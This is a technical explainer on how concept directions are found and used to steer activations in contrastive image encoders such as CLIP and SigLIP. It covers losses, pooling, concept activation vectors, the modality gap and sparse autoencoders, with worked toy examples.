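# Steering Concepts in Contrastive Image Encoders such as SigLIP

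## What is a contrastive image encoder, and what does steering a concept in it mean?

A contrastive image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, that can be compared with the vectors of written captions. It is trained together with a text encoder, which produces the caption vectors, on images from the web and the text beside them. Training moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs and presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). Google DeepMind's SigLIP followed two years later with a different training loss. People use such encoders to classify and search for pictures, and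 developers connect them to language models to answer questions about images.

The encoder's final output is a single vector called the embedding. Vectors computed earlier in the network are called activations. Some directions in the spaces of these vectors appear to represent concepts that a person would recognise, such as a watermark, blond hair or a dragon. Steering a concept means moving activations or embeddings along its direction while the model runs, without changing the model's weights. The vectors available to move depend on the architecture.

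### From patches to one embedding

Most encoders of this kind are vision transformers. The transformer is a network design from language processing, where its input is a sequence of tokens, roughly words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into square patches and treated each patch as a token. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels wide gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. With the default settings in Hugging Face's *SigLIP* documentation, the base SigLIP encoder takes images of 224 × 224 pixels and uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned matrix maps the pixel values of each patch to a vector of 768 numbers. The network then adds a learned position vector to each one, since otherwise identical patches at the top and bottom of the image would have the same vector.

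These tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base model. Each layer first runs self-attention, in which every token takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token and do not overwrite it:

$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

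Here LN is a normalisation that keeps the numbers in a steady range. The additions matter for steering because a vector added to a token at layer 5 stays in the running sum through to layer 12, together with whatever the layers in between compute in response to it.

After the last layer there are 196 vectors and the model needs one. CLIP's vision transformer solves this with an extra token, the class token, which belongs to no patch and is there from the first layer. Attention fills it with information from the patches as it goes up the stack. Its final state, after a normalisation and a linear projection into the space that images and texts share, is the embedding. (Some CLIP models use an older convolutional design in place of the transformer, and those have no class token.)

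SigLIP has no class token either. As Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, set out, it pools the patches once, after the last layer, with a learned query vector $q$. The head computes a key $k_i$ and a value $u_i$ from each patch token, weights each patch by how well its key matches the query, and passes the weighted sum through an MLP:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}, \qquad \text{embedding} = \text{MLP}\Big(\sum_i a_i u_i\Big)$$

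(This leaves out a fixed scaling factor and the final rescaling to length one.) The class token was dropped to save memory. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) found about the same accuracy with and without it, but adding it to 256 patches makes 257 tokens, which Google's chips pad to the next multiple of 128, using up to 50% more memory.

The difference decides where an edit can go.

| Where the edit goes | CLIP (vision transformer) | SigLIP |
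|---|---|---|
| Patch tokens, before the last layer | Reaches the embedding through the class token's attention | Reaches the embedding through later layers and the pooling head |
| Class token, at any layer | Possible | No such token |
| Patch tokens, after the last layer | No effect on the embedding | Feeds straight into the pooling head |
| Final embedding | Possible | Possible |

So a recipe for editing CLIP's class token at layer 10, for example, has no exact counterpart in SigLIP. Intervening in SigLIP before the pooling means editing patch tokens, either all of them or a chosen few. If the key and value maps are linear, as they usually are in attention, adding the same vector to every patch token that enters the pooling head changes every score $q \cdot k_i$ by the same amount. The weights $a_i$ then stay the same, and the pooled sum shifts by a fixed vector. Editing only the patches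 over a watermark, by contrast, also changes how much weight those patches get.

### The two training losses

Take a batch of $N$ images with their captions. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $y_j$ that of caption $j$, both rescaled to length one, so that $x_i \cdot y_j$ is their cosine similarity. All the pairings together make an $N \times N$ table with the true pairs on its diagonal. CLIP's loss treats each row and each column of the table as a multiple-choice question:

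$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first term rewards picking the right caption for an image from all the captions in the batch, and the second rewards picking the right image for a caption. The learned scale $t$ sharpens the choice. Radford and colleagues started it at 1/0.07, about 14, capped it at 100, and used batches of 32,768 pairs. Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* that the drawback of this family of losses is that the result depends on what else is in the batch, so training often needs very large batches.

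Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the multiple choice with a separate yes-or-no question for every cell of the table, namely whether this image and this caption belong together:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and both $t$ and the bias $b$ are learned. (The equation printed in the SigLIP paper has the opposite sign on $b$. The form above agrees with the paper's own pseudocode and with Pham and colleagues.)

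The bias is there because mismatched pairs vastly outnumber matched ones. A batch of about 16,000 pairs contains 268 million mismatches. Training starts from $t = 10$ and $b = -10$, so an image and an unrelated caption with a cosine near zero begin with a match probability of $\sigma(-10)$, about 1 in 22,000. That is roughly the true share of matches in a batch of that size, so the first training steps don't have to correct a large overestimate. The gain is small. In a test with batches of 8,000, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes) was 63.0% with this starting bias, 62.0% with no bias and 61.7% with a bias that started at zero.

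When Zhai and colleagues trained models with each loss on the same data, the sigmoid loss did better at batch sizes below about 32,000, and the gap shrank as batches grew. The gap between the released models is larger. The base SigLIP with 196 patches scores 76.2% on ImageNet, while the CLIP of the same size scores 68.3%. But those two models were also trained on different data, so the difference can't be attributed to the loss alone. Likewise, if a steering edit works on CLIP and fails on SigLIP, the cause may be the loss, the pooling or the training data.

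### Zero-shot classification

Most steering tests score the encoder by zero-shot classification, which requires no classifier training. The experimenter writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Their best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 (a standard image classifier from 2015) without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

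The wording of the prompts affects accuracy. A class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet includes both the bird and the machine called "crane", and "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete. The template alone added 1.3 percentage points to accuracy on ImageNet, and averaging the text embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5. A steered encoder's score therefore depends on the prompts as well as on the edit.

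For CLIP, the last step is a softmax, which turns the scaled cosines into probabilities that sum to one over the listed classes. SigLIP has two conventions for this step. Hugging Face's example code applies a sigmoid to each label separately. This matches the training, since SigLIP's loss yields the probability that one image and one text match rather than normalised class probabilities, as *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) notes. *BiCLIP* (2026) instead describes a softmax over all the candidate classes as typical for SigLIP too.

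A toy case shows how far apart the two can be. Let the embeddings have only two dimensions, with the image at (0.6, 0.8), the text "dog" at (1, 0) and the text "cat" at (0, 1). The cosines are 0.6 for dog and 0.8 for cat. With $t = 10$, the softmax gives cat 88% and dog 12%. With $t = 10$ and $b = -10$, the sigmoid gives cat 12% and dog 2%. Cat wins either way, and the two conventions will always agree on the winner, because the scale and the bias are the same for every label. But "the probability of cat" is a different quantity in each, and a steering result in probabilities means little until one knows which of them the experimenter used. (Trained encoders end up with other values of $t$ and $b$. These are only the starting ones.)

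### What SigLIP 2 changed

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) keeps SigLIP's architecture so that users can swap in the new weights and tokenizer, but it changes the training. Alongside the sigmoid loss, a decoder learns to write captions and link phrases to regions of the image. The released model omits this decoder. The last fifth of training adds two losses that use only images. In the first, the encoder receives a crop and has to match what a slowly updated copy of itself produces from the whole image. In the second, half of the image's patches are hidden, and the encoder has to predict their features.

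The training data also changed and covers 109 languages, with 90% of the pairs from English web pages. The base model's ImageNet accuracy at 256 pixels rose from 76.7% to 79.1%. On a test of finding images from captions in 36 languages, the share of searches whose first result was correct rose from 22.5% to 40.7%. The NaFlex variant accepts images at several resolutions and in nearly their original proportions, so the number of patch tokens varies from image to image.

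Every place where one can edit SigLIP also exists in SigLIP 2, but the vectors there come from a different training run. SigLIP 2's image-only losses also act on the patch tokens before pooling, which are the vectors that an edit inside SigLIP has to change. A steering direction found in SigLIP therefore may not carry over to SigLIP 2.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to directions. Researchers hold weaker and stronger versions of it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which some features are approximately linear directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. Steering needs only the weak form, and only for the concept being steered. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats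 the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. On the usual reading, which *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) formulates for language models, the strength of a concept in an activation $h$ is the length of $h$'s projection onto the concept's direction, which is $v \cdot h$ for a direction $v$ of length one.

For image encoders there is a theoretical argument, from Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. Training data contain many pictures of a cat on a person and few, if any, of a person on a cat, yet the prompt "a photo of a person" ought to work on both. The paper asks what embeddings must look like if a linear classifier is to cope with combinations it has never met. It sets three requirements. The classifier must be able to express every combination,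 it must get the unseen ones right after learning from a subset, and its probabilities must not depend on which valid subset it learned from. For concepts that are either absent (0) or present (1), and a classifier that learns by gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss, these requirements force each embedding into a sum with one term per concept:

$$h = u_{1,c_1} + u_{2,c_2} + \dots + u_{k,c_k}, \qquad c_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

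They also force the difference vectors $u_{i,1} - u_{i,0}$ of different concepts to be orthogonal. In such an encoder, steering by adding $u_{i,1} - u_{i,0}$ would switch concept $i$ on without changing any other concept.

Uselis and colleagues found partial factorisation of this kind, with nearly perpendicular concept vectors, in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO (an image encoder that learns without captions). The encoders with more of it handled unseen combinations better. Partial factorisation is about what one would expect, because the proof applies only to encoders that generalise perfectly, and contrastive encoders often fail on unusual combinations. There is also evidence against the hypothesis, though an approximate direction may be good enough for a practical edit.

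### Three ways to edit a vector

The simplest edit adds the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative value weakens the concept. Every image gets the same shift, whether or not it contains the concept.

Erasure by projection removes whatever part of $h$ lies along $v$:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Afterwards $v \cdot h' = 0$, so repeating the operation changes nothing. Here the size of the change depends on the image, and a representation with no component along $v$ does not change.

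The third edit needs a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It gives $h = \sum_k a_k d_k + e$, where $d_k$ are the dictionary directions, $a_k$ their coefficients on this image, and $e$ is everything the sum fails to capture (a constant offset is included in it). Setting the coefficient of feature $k$ to a chosen value $c$ then means

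$$h' = h + (c - a_k)\,d_k$$

Setting $c = 0$ turns the feature off, and a large $c$ turns it strongly on. Turning it off resembles erasure, but the two agree only when $a_k$ equals $d_k \cdot h$, which is generally not the case when the dictionary has thousands of overlapping directions. If the experimenter drops $e$ and gives the encoder only the reconstructed sum, the activation changes even if no coefficient is edited.

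"Steerable" has a second meaning in this field. *Steerable Visual Representations* (Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerViT, an encoder that takes a text instruction such as "remote control" along with the image and shifts its output towards that object. SteerViT requires training 21 million new parameters inside a frozen network, whereas steering along a concept direction adds no parameters to the encoder.

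The encoder classes the toy image at (0.6, 0.8) as a cat. Adding 0.5 along the dog direction gives (1.1, 0.8). That vector is about 1.36 long, and rescaling it to length one gives roughly (0.81, 0.59), which the encoder classes as a dog. Rescaling multiplies every class score by the same factor, so it never changes which class scores highest. Any strength above 0.2 would have changed the label to dog. The probability of dog rises from 12% to 90% under the softmax, but only from 2% to 13% under the sigmoid.

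Erasing the cat direction instead gives (0.6, 0), which rescales to (1, 0). This is also classified as a dog, and more strongly than the result of the addition, because only the dog component remains and rescaling raises it from 0.6 to 1. In a 768-dimensional embedding, much more would remain after the erasure, so rescaling would usually boost any one class far less. Setting a coefficient also works. If the dictionary consists of the two axes, lowering the cat coefficient from 0.8 to 0.3 gives (0.6, 0.3), which is again classified as a dog.

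Adding $\alpha v$ to the final image embedding changes a class's score by $\alpha\, w \cdot v$ before rescaling, where $w$ is the text embedding of the class, so one can calculate the new label in advance. An edit at an earlier layer passes through attention and MLPs first, so one has to run the model to find the new label.

In real embeddings, unlike in the toy example, the vectors for "dog" and "cat" are not at right angles, because dogs and cats have much in common (both are pets, both have fur). If their cosine were 0.5, erasing cat from an image with a cat score of 0.8 would also lower its dog score by 0.4. Real image and text embeddings also occupy different regions, whereas the toy example puts them in the same one. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes this "modality gap" for CLIP, whose image and text embeddings lie on separate, offset parts of the sphere, and *BiCLIP*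 reports that SigLIP has one too. The text embedding of "dog" is therefore not where pictures of dogs are, and adding it to an image embedding adds some of the dog concept along with whatever distinguishes captions from photographs. Subtracting one caption's vector from another's cancels much of that shared offset.

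## How are concept directions found from labelled images or text?

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gave an early general method for finding concept directions. The method was developed to test whether an image classifier relies on concepts outside its own list of classes, such as stripes when it recognises zebras. Experimenters run a few dozen images that show the concept and a set of random images through the network, and record the activations at one layer. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. Its decision boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the concept activation vector is perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the side with the concept.

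Kim and colleagues used the vector to measure and did not steer with it. If $s_k(h)$ is the network's score for class $k$ given the activation $h$, the sensitivity of that class to the concept is

$$S = \nabla s_k(h) \cdot v = \frac{d}{d\alpha}\, s_k(h + \alpha v)\Big|_{\alpha = 0}$$

This is the slope of the steering curve at strength zero. The summary score is the share of a class's images with a positive slope.

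Even two random sets of images yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. They also trained classifiers to separate related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, because the vectors for such concepts overlap heavily when each is trained against random images. They ran these experiments on ordinary image classifiers (GoogLeNet and Inception V3). *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) applied the later methods described below to the final embeddings of SigLIP, CLIP and the caption-free encoder DINOv2, usually with 500 images in each set.

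### Three formulas for one direction

The simplest method needs no classifier. Let $m_+$ be the average activation of the images with the concept and $m_-$ the average of those without it. The difference of means is

$$v = m_+ - m_-$$

A variant takes the median of each coordinate in place of the average, so that a few unusual images have less influence.

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, start from the average $m$ of all the images together and take the mean offset of the concept images from it:

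$$v_{\text{Fast}} = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in +} (h_i - m) = m_+ - m$$

With equal numbers of images with and without the concept, $m = (m_+ + m_-)/2$, so $v_{\text{Fast}} = (m_+ - m_-)/2$, which is half the difference of means. With unequal numbers, the factor of one half becomes the share of images without the concept. Rescaling the vector to length one removes this factor in both cases.

PatCAV, the pattern-based vector of Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, looks quite different. It fits each coordinate of the activation as a linear function of the label $y$, which is 1 with the concept and 0 without, and collects the slopes:

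$$v_{\text{Pat}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(h, y)}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

Let $r$ be the share of images with the concept. The average of $hy$ is $r\,m_+$, the average of $h$ is $r\,m_+ + (1-r)\,m_-$, and the average of $y$ is $r$. Hence

$$\text{Cov}(h,y) = r\,m_+ - r\big(r\,m_+ + (1-r)\,m_-\big) = r(1-r)(m_+ - m_-)$$

The variance of a 0/1 label is $r(1-r)$, so the quotient is exactly $m_+ - m_-$. In experiments by Zaigrajew and colleagues, the vectors from all three formulas had pairwise cosines above 0.99, so agreement among them does not independently confirm a result.

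FastCAV finds concept vectors faster than training a classifier does. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured an average speed-up of 46 times over the usual support vector machine, which is useful when finding vectors for hundreds of concepts at every layer.

### Why a classifier's weights can miss the concept

Two linear classifiers are in common use. Write the label as $t = 1$ with the concept and $t = -1$ without. A linear support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets:

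$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\big(0,\ 1 - t_i(w \cdot h_i + b)\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert$$

Logistic regression models the probability that the concept is present as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ and fits $w$ and $b$ to make the observed labels as likely as possible, usually with a similar penalty on large weights. In both cases the concept direction is $w$, rescaled to length one.

These weights are chosen to detect the concept as well as possible. Steering requires the direction in which an activation changes when the concept appears, which can differ from the weights. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, $p$ and $q$. The number $q$ is 1 for a bright photograph and −1 for a dark one. The number $p$ equals $q$, plus 1 if the photograph has a watermark.

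| | Bright | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Watermarked | (2, 1) | (0, −1) |

A watermark moves every image by (1, 0), so that is the concept direction. The difference of means recovers it, since the watermarked images average (1, 0) and the clean ones (0, 0). But $p$ alone is a poor detector, because a bright clean image has a higher $p$ than a dark watermarked one. The quantity $p - q$ detects watermarks perfectly, since it is 1 for every watermarked image and 0 for every clean one. An SVM with a weak penalty therefore learns the weights (1, −1), which are at 45 degrees to the concept direction. The weight on $q$ only cancels the brightness in $p$.

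Pahde and colleagues prove more generally that, with Gaussian noise, both classifiers produce a tilted vector if the tilt reduces the spread within each set. Scale is also a problem, because multiplying one coordinate by 1,000 makes the concept's effect on that coordinate 1,000 times larger but its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression 1,000 times smaller. In the watermark example, a heavier penalty turns the weights away from (1, −1) and towards the difference of means.

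To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues measured how activations changed when they added an artefact to an image, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. In all 13 convolutional layers of the classifier VGG16, PatCAV was closer to the measured change than the SVM's weights were, although the SVM better separated images with the artefact from those without it. VGG16 is not a contrastive encoder, but the argument doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

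How each direction affects steering depends on the edit. Subtracting (1, 0) from the bright watermarked image (2, 1) gives (1, 1), its clean twin. The shortest move along the SVM's direction that brings $p - q$ to 0 ends at (1.5, 1.5), which makes the watermark undetectable but raises the brightness reading from 1 to 1.5. With erasure by projection, removing the SVM's direction leaves clean images unchanged, whereas removing (1, 0) turns the clean image (1, 1) into (0, 1) and loses the brightness stored in $p$. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas) accordingly gives each concept two directions, one for writing it into the activation and one for reading it out.

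For noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the classical Fisher discriminant has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(m_+ - m_-)$. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that if the noise is equally strong in all directions and uncorrelated, $\Sigma^{-1}$ only rescales the vector, so the weights point in the same direction as the difference of means. In the watermark example, with small independent noise of variance 0.1 added to $p$ and $q$, the Fisher weights are roughly (1, −0.91), close to the SVM's weights.

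### Principal axes, pairs and single coordinates

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axis along which a set of activations varies most. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried it on all the images together and on the concept images alone. Neither version compares images that have the concept with images that lack it, so PCA finds the concept's axis only if the concept is the largest source of variation. In the watermark example, brightness varies more than the watermark does, so PCA mostly finds brightness.

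LAT (linear artificial tomography), a method from research on language models, improves on this by working with differences. It pairs each image that has the concept with one that lacks it, subtracts their activations and rescales the difference to length one:

$$\delta_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{\lVert h_i^+ - h_i^- \rVert}$$

The concept direction is the main axis of these differences, so it depends on how the images are paired. Counterfactual pairs show the same photograph with and without the watermark. In the example, the difference within each such pair is (1, 0), and so is the main axis, provided the average difference isn't subtracted first, which would leave nothing. If the bright watermarked image is instead paired with the dark clean one, and the dark watermarked image with the bright clean one, the axis becomes (0.66, 0.75), which is mostly brightness again. Zaigrajew and colleagues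 used counterfactual pairs for artificial watermarks and image corruptions, where they could make them, and random pairs for natural attributes.

The difference of means does not depend on how the images are paired, because the average of the differences is the same for any pairing. Counterfactual pairs still help, because both sets then contain the same backgrounds, which cancel when the means are subtracted.

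PCA and LAT also return an axis whose sign is arbitrary, so one has to check which direction represents the concept before adding the vector. The sign doesn't affect erasure by projection.

AurA treats every coordinate as a detector of its own. For coordinate $j$ it computes the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept has a higher value there than a random image without it, and sets

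$$v_j = \max\big(0,\ 2(\text{AUC}_j - 0.5)\big)$$

AurA gives weight 1 to a coordinate that separates the sets perfectly by rising when the concept appears. It gives weight 0 to uninformative coordinates and to any that fall when the concept appears, so it can't represent a concept by a decrease. If the watermark had lowered $p$ instead of raising it, AurA would have returned no direction.

| Method | What it needs | Result in the watermark example |
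|---|---|---|
| Difference of means or medians, FastCAV, PatCAV | Images labelled with and without the concept | (1, 0) |
| SVM, logistic regression | The same, and a choice of penalty | (0.71, −0.71) with a weak penalty |
| PCA on all images | Images of both kinds, labels unused | (0.75, 0.66) |
| PCA on concept images | Only images with the concept | (0.71, 0.71) |
| LAT, counterfactual pairs | Two versions of each image | (1, 0) |
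| LAT, mismatched pairs | Labelled images | (0.66, 0.75) |
| AurA | Labelled images | (1, 0) |

All vectors are rescaled to length one. The methods also differ in how many images they need. On SigLIP embeddings of celebrity faces, the averaging methods and LAT levelled off at about 300 images per side, while the classifiers were still improving as the number approached 500.

### Directions from captions, and the modality gap

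Contrastive encoders, unlike ordinary image classifiers, also allow concept directions to be derived from text. For example, the text embedding of "a photo of a dog" can serve as a dog direction without any labelled images. However, this direction applies only in the final embedding space. SigLIP's patch tokens before the pooling head have no text counterpart, so using a text-derived direction on them would require a learned map from the final embedding space to the patch-token space.

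The main obstacle is the modality gap between image and text embeddings. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it as the difference between the two averages:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$$

$\Delta$ had a length of 0.82 for CLIP's embeddings of 5,000 photographs and their captions, which lie on a sphere of radius 1. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) tested eight SigLIP models on ImageNet, and in every one a flat boundary separated all the image embeddings from all the text embeddings. *Fill the Gap* (2025) mixed 2,500 images with their 2,500 captions and searched the collection with an image as the query. With the original embeddings of the models tested, including SigLIP, almost all the images ranked ahead of the texts, even texts that described the query.

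It may seem odd that training to bring pictures and captions together leaves them apart. A construction that Bangachev and colleagues build on makes it easier to see. Take vectors $W_i$ of length one on which images and captions agree perfectly, and add one coordinate with opposite signs for the two:

$$x_i = \big(\delta W_i,\ \sqrt{1-\delta^2}\big), \qquad y_i = \big(\delta W_i,\ -\sqrt{1-\delta^2}\big)$$

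Every image–text cosine changes from $W_i \cdot W_j$ to $\delta^2\, W_i \cdot W_j - (1 - \delta^2)$. The learned scale $t$ can undo the factor $\delta^2$. SigLIP's bias $b$ can undo the constant, which cancels in CLIP's softmax. The loss is then unchanged, even though a plane now separates all the images from all the texts. The training losses compare images only with texts, and *Cross the Gap* (2025) notes that in both CLIP and SigLIP they don't directly constrain the distance between two images or between two texts.

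This shows that a gap need not increase the loss. Bangachev and colleagues go further, proving that any solution with zero loss must separate images from texts if there are more pairs than dimensions and the cosine threshold between matches and mismatches is close enough to zero relative to the margin around it. Real models only approach zero loss, so the theorem helps explain their gap but doesn't strictly apply to them. Liang and colleagues found a gap even between encoders with random weights, because each network squeezes its outputs into its own narrow cone, and argued that training preserves it. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed that cause and several others in an idealised setting and still found a gap at the end of training.

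For steering, the cause matters less than the correction. *Hide and Seek* (2026) models a CLIP embedding as a centre for its modality plus an offset for the concept, so that "an image of a dog" has the embedding $\mu_{\text{text}} + V_{\text{dog}}$. If an image is $\mu_{\text{img}} + V_x$, the product of the two has four terms:

$$V_{\text{dog}} \cdot V_x + V_{\text{dog}} \cdot \mu_{\text{img}} + \mu_{\text{text}} \cdot V_x + \mu_{\text{text}} \cdot \mu_{\text{img}}$$

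Only $V_{\text{dog}} \cdot V_x$ reflects whether the image shows a dog, and subtracting the centres removes the other terms. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which also uses CLIP, puts the concept into several caption templates and averages their embeddings. It then subtracts the average embedding of the 13,000 most frequent words in a set of captions and rescales the result to length one. For images, it subtracts the average image embedding and rescales in the same way. The method therefore needs only words to define the concept and unlabelled images to compute the image centre.

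The difference between two caption embeddings doesn't need this centring, because $\mu_{\text{text}}$ cancels. In *DOS* (2025), adding "Arctic" minus "Desert" to the CLIP text embedding of "A camel" made an image generator show the camel on snow instead of sand. This is only indirect evidence that the same difference would work on the embedding of a photograph, because the edit was to a text embedding.

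Researchers disagree about how well centring works. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to narrow the gap after training, by shifting one modality or deleting a few dimensions, could lower performance. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on models including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. In a learned dictionary of directions, some were active for both images and texts, and others for only one. The difference between the average image and text embeddings accounts for most of the gap, but the single-modality directions also carry information that varies from image to image or text to text, which a constant shift can't remove. Deleting these directions closed the gap without harming performance. Restricting vector arithmetic to the shared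 directions kept edited embeddings within the normal range of embeddings, which makes this a promising refinement for text-derived steering on SigLIP.

### SpLiCE and its limits

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, turned text-derived directions into a full description of an image. Their vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of web captions, after removing near-duplicates. Each entry's text embedding, centred and rescaled, becomes one column of a matrix $C$. For a centred image embedding $z$, SpLiCE solves

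$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ \lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, leaving about 5 to 20 words per image. The weights can't be negative, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Adding the image centre back to $Cw$ and rescaling gives a reconstructed embedding. To steer, one sets a word's weight to zero before this step.

The approach assumes that concepts combine by addition in the embedding. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two ImageNet pictures on one blank canvas. The best weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings had weights of 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average. Its cosine with the embedding of the canvas was only 0.76, so addition is a fair approximation but leaves a sizeable remainder.

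In a steering test on celebrity faces, rewriting the CLIP embeddings in words lowered zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses from 0.91 to 0.88. Removing "glasses" and "eyewear" from those words lowered it further to 0.69, while accuracy on gender went from 0.97 to 0.96. The test used OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, not SigLIP.

The reconstructions kept much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy but were often no closer to the original embedding, by cosine similarity, than reconstructions from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to non-semantic content in the embedding. Missing words also contribute, since adding ImageNet's class names, many of them animal species, significantly raised accuracy on ImageNet. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a fixed vocabulary can leave reconstruction errors when it doesn't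 match the model's own concepts. Its method instead finds directions in the image embeddings first and uses text only to name them.

Directions found from words can be ambiguous because CLIP also reads text in images. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP on colour words printed in the wrong colour, such as "RED" in blue ink, and compared each image's embedding with the text embeddings of the two colours. The image embedding was closer to the written colour in 87 of 90 cases and to the ink colour in 3. In CLIP, a direction taken from the word "red" can therefore respond to the written word as well as the colour, and an edit meant to remove the colour may also remove the writing.

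## How are concept directions found without labels?

The methods described so far start with a chosen concept and find a direction for it. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, and the experimenter then works out what each direction represents. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, but it can also produce directions that don't match anything a person would name.

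### Why single neurons can be hard to read

A network's neurons (the hidden units inside each MLP, or the channels of a convolutional network) already provide one set of candidate directions. But many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image classifier responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

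The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps a little with the others. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts, with a cat's face at (0.5, 0.87), the front of a car at (0.5, −0.87) and a bird at (−1, 0). The first neuron has the value 0.5 for both the cat and the car, so it looks polysemantic. The two can still be distinguished by their directions. The dot products of the cat's activation with the cat, car and bird directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so setting negative values to zero leaves only the cat.

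If a cat and a car appear together, the activation is (1, 0) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts register at half strength. This interference tends to grow with the number of concepts present, so superposition works best when each image contains only a few. Sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that each image does contain only a few.

### Inside a sparse autoencoder

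The encoder computes one score for every direction in the dictionary, which usually has several times more directions than the activation $h$ has numbers:

$$s = W(h - b) + c$$

A sparsity rule then turns the scores $s$ into coefficients $a$, most of which are zero. The decoder adds up the dictionary directions in those proportions:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_k a_k d_k$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions $d_k$ together to make the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$. The general form of the loss is

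$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(a)$$

where $S(a)$ is a penalty on using many features. No labels enter at any point.

The variants differ mainly in the sparsity rule. The original version sets negative scores to zero and uses the L1 penalty, $S(a) = \sum_k a_k$. This penalty also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. If the directions were at right angles, the loss for one feature would be $(s - a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = s - \lambda/2$, so every active feature would be $\lambda/2$ too small.

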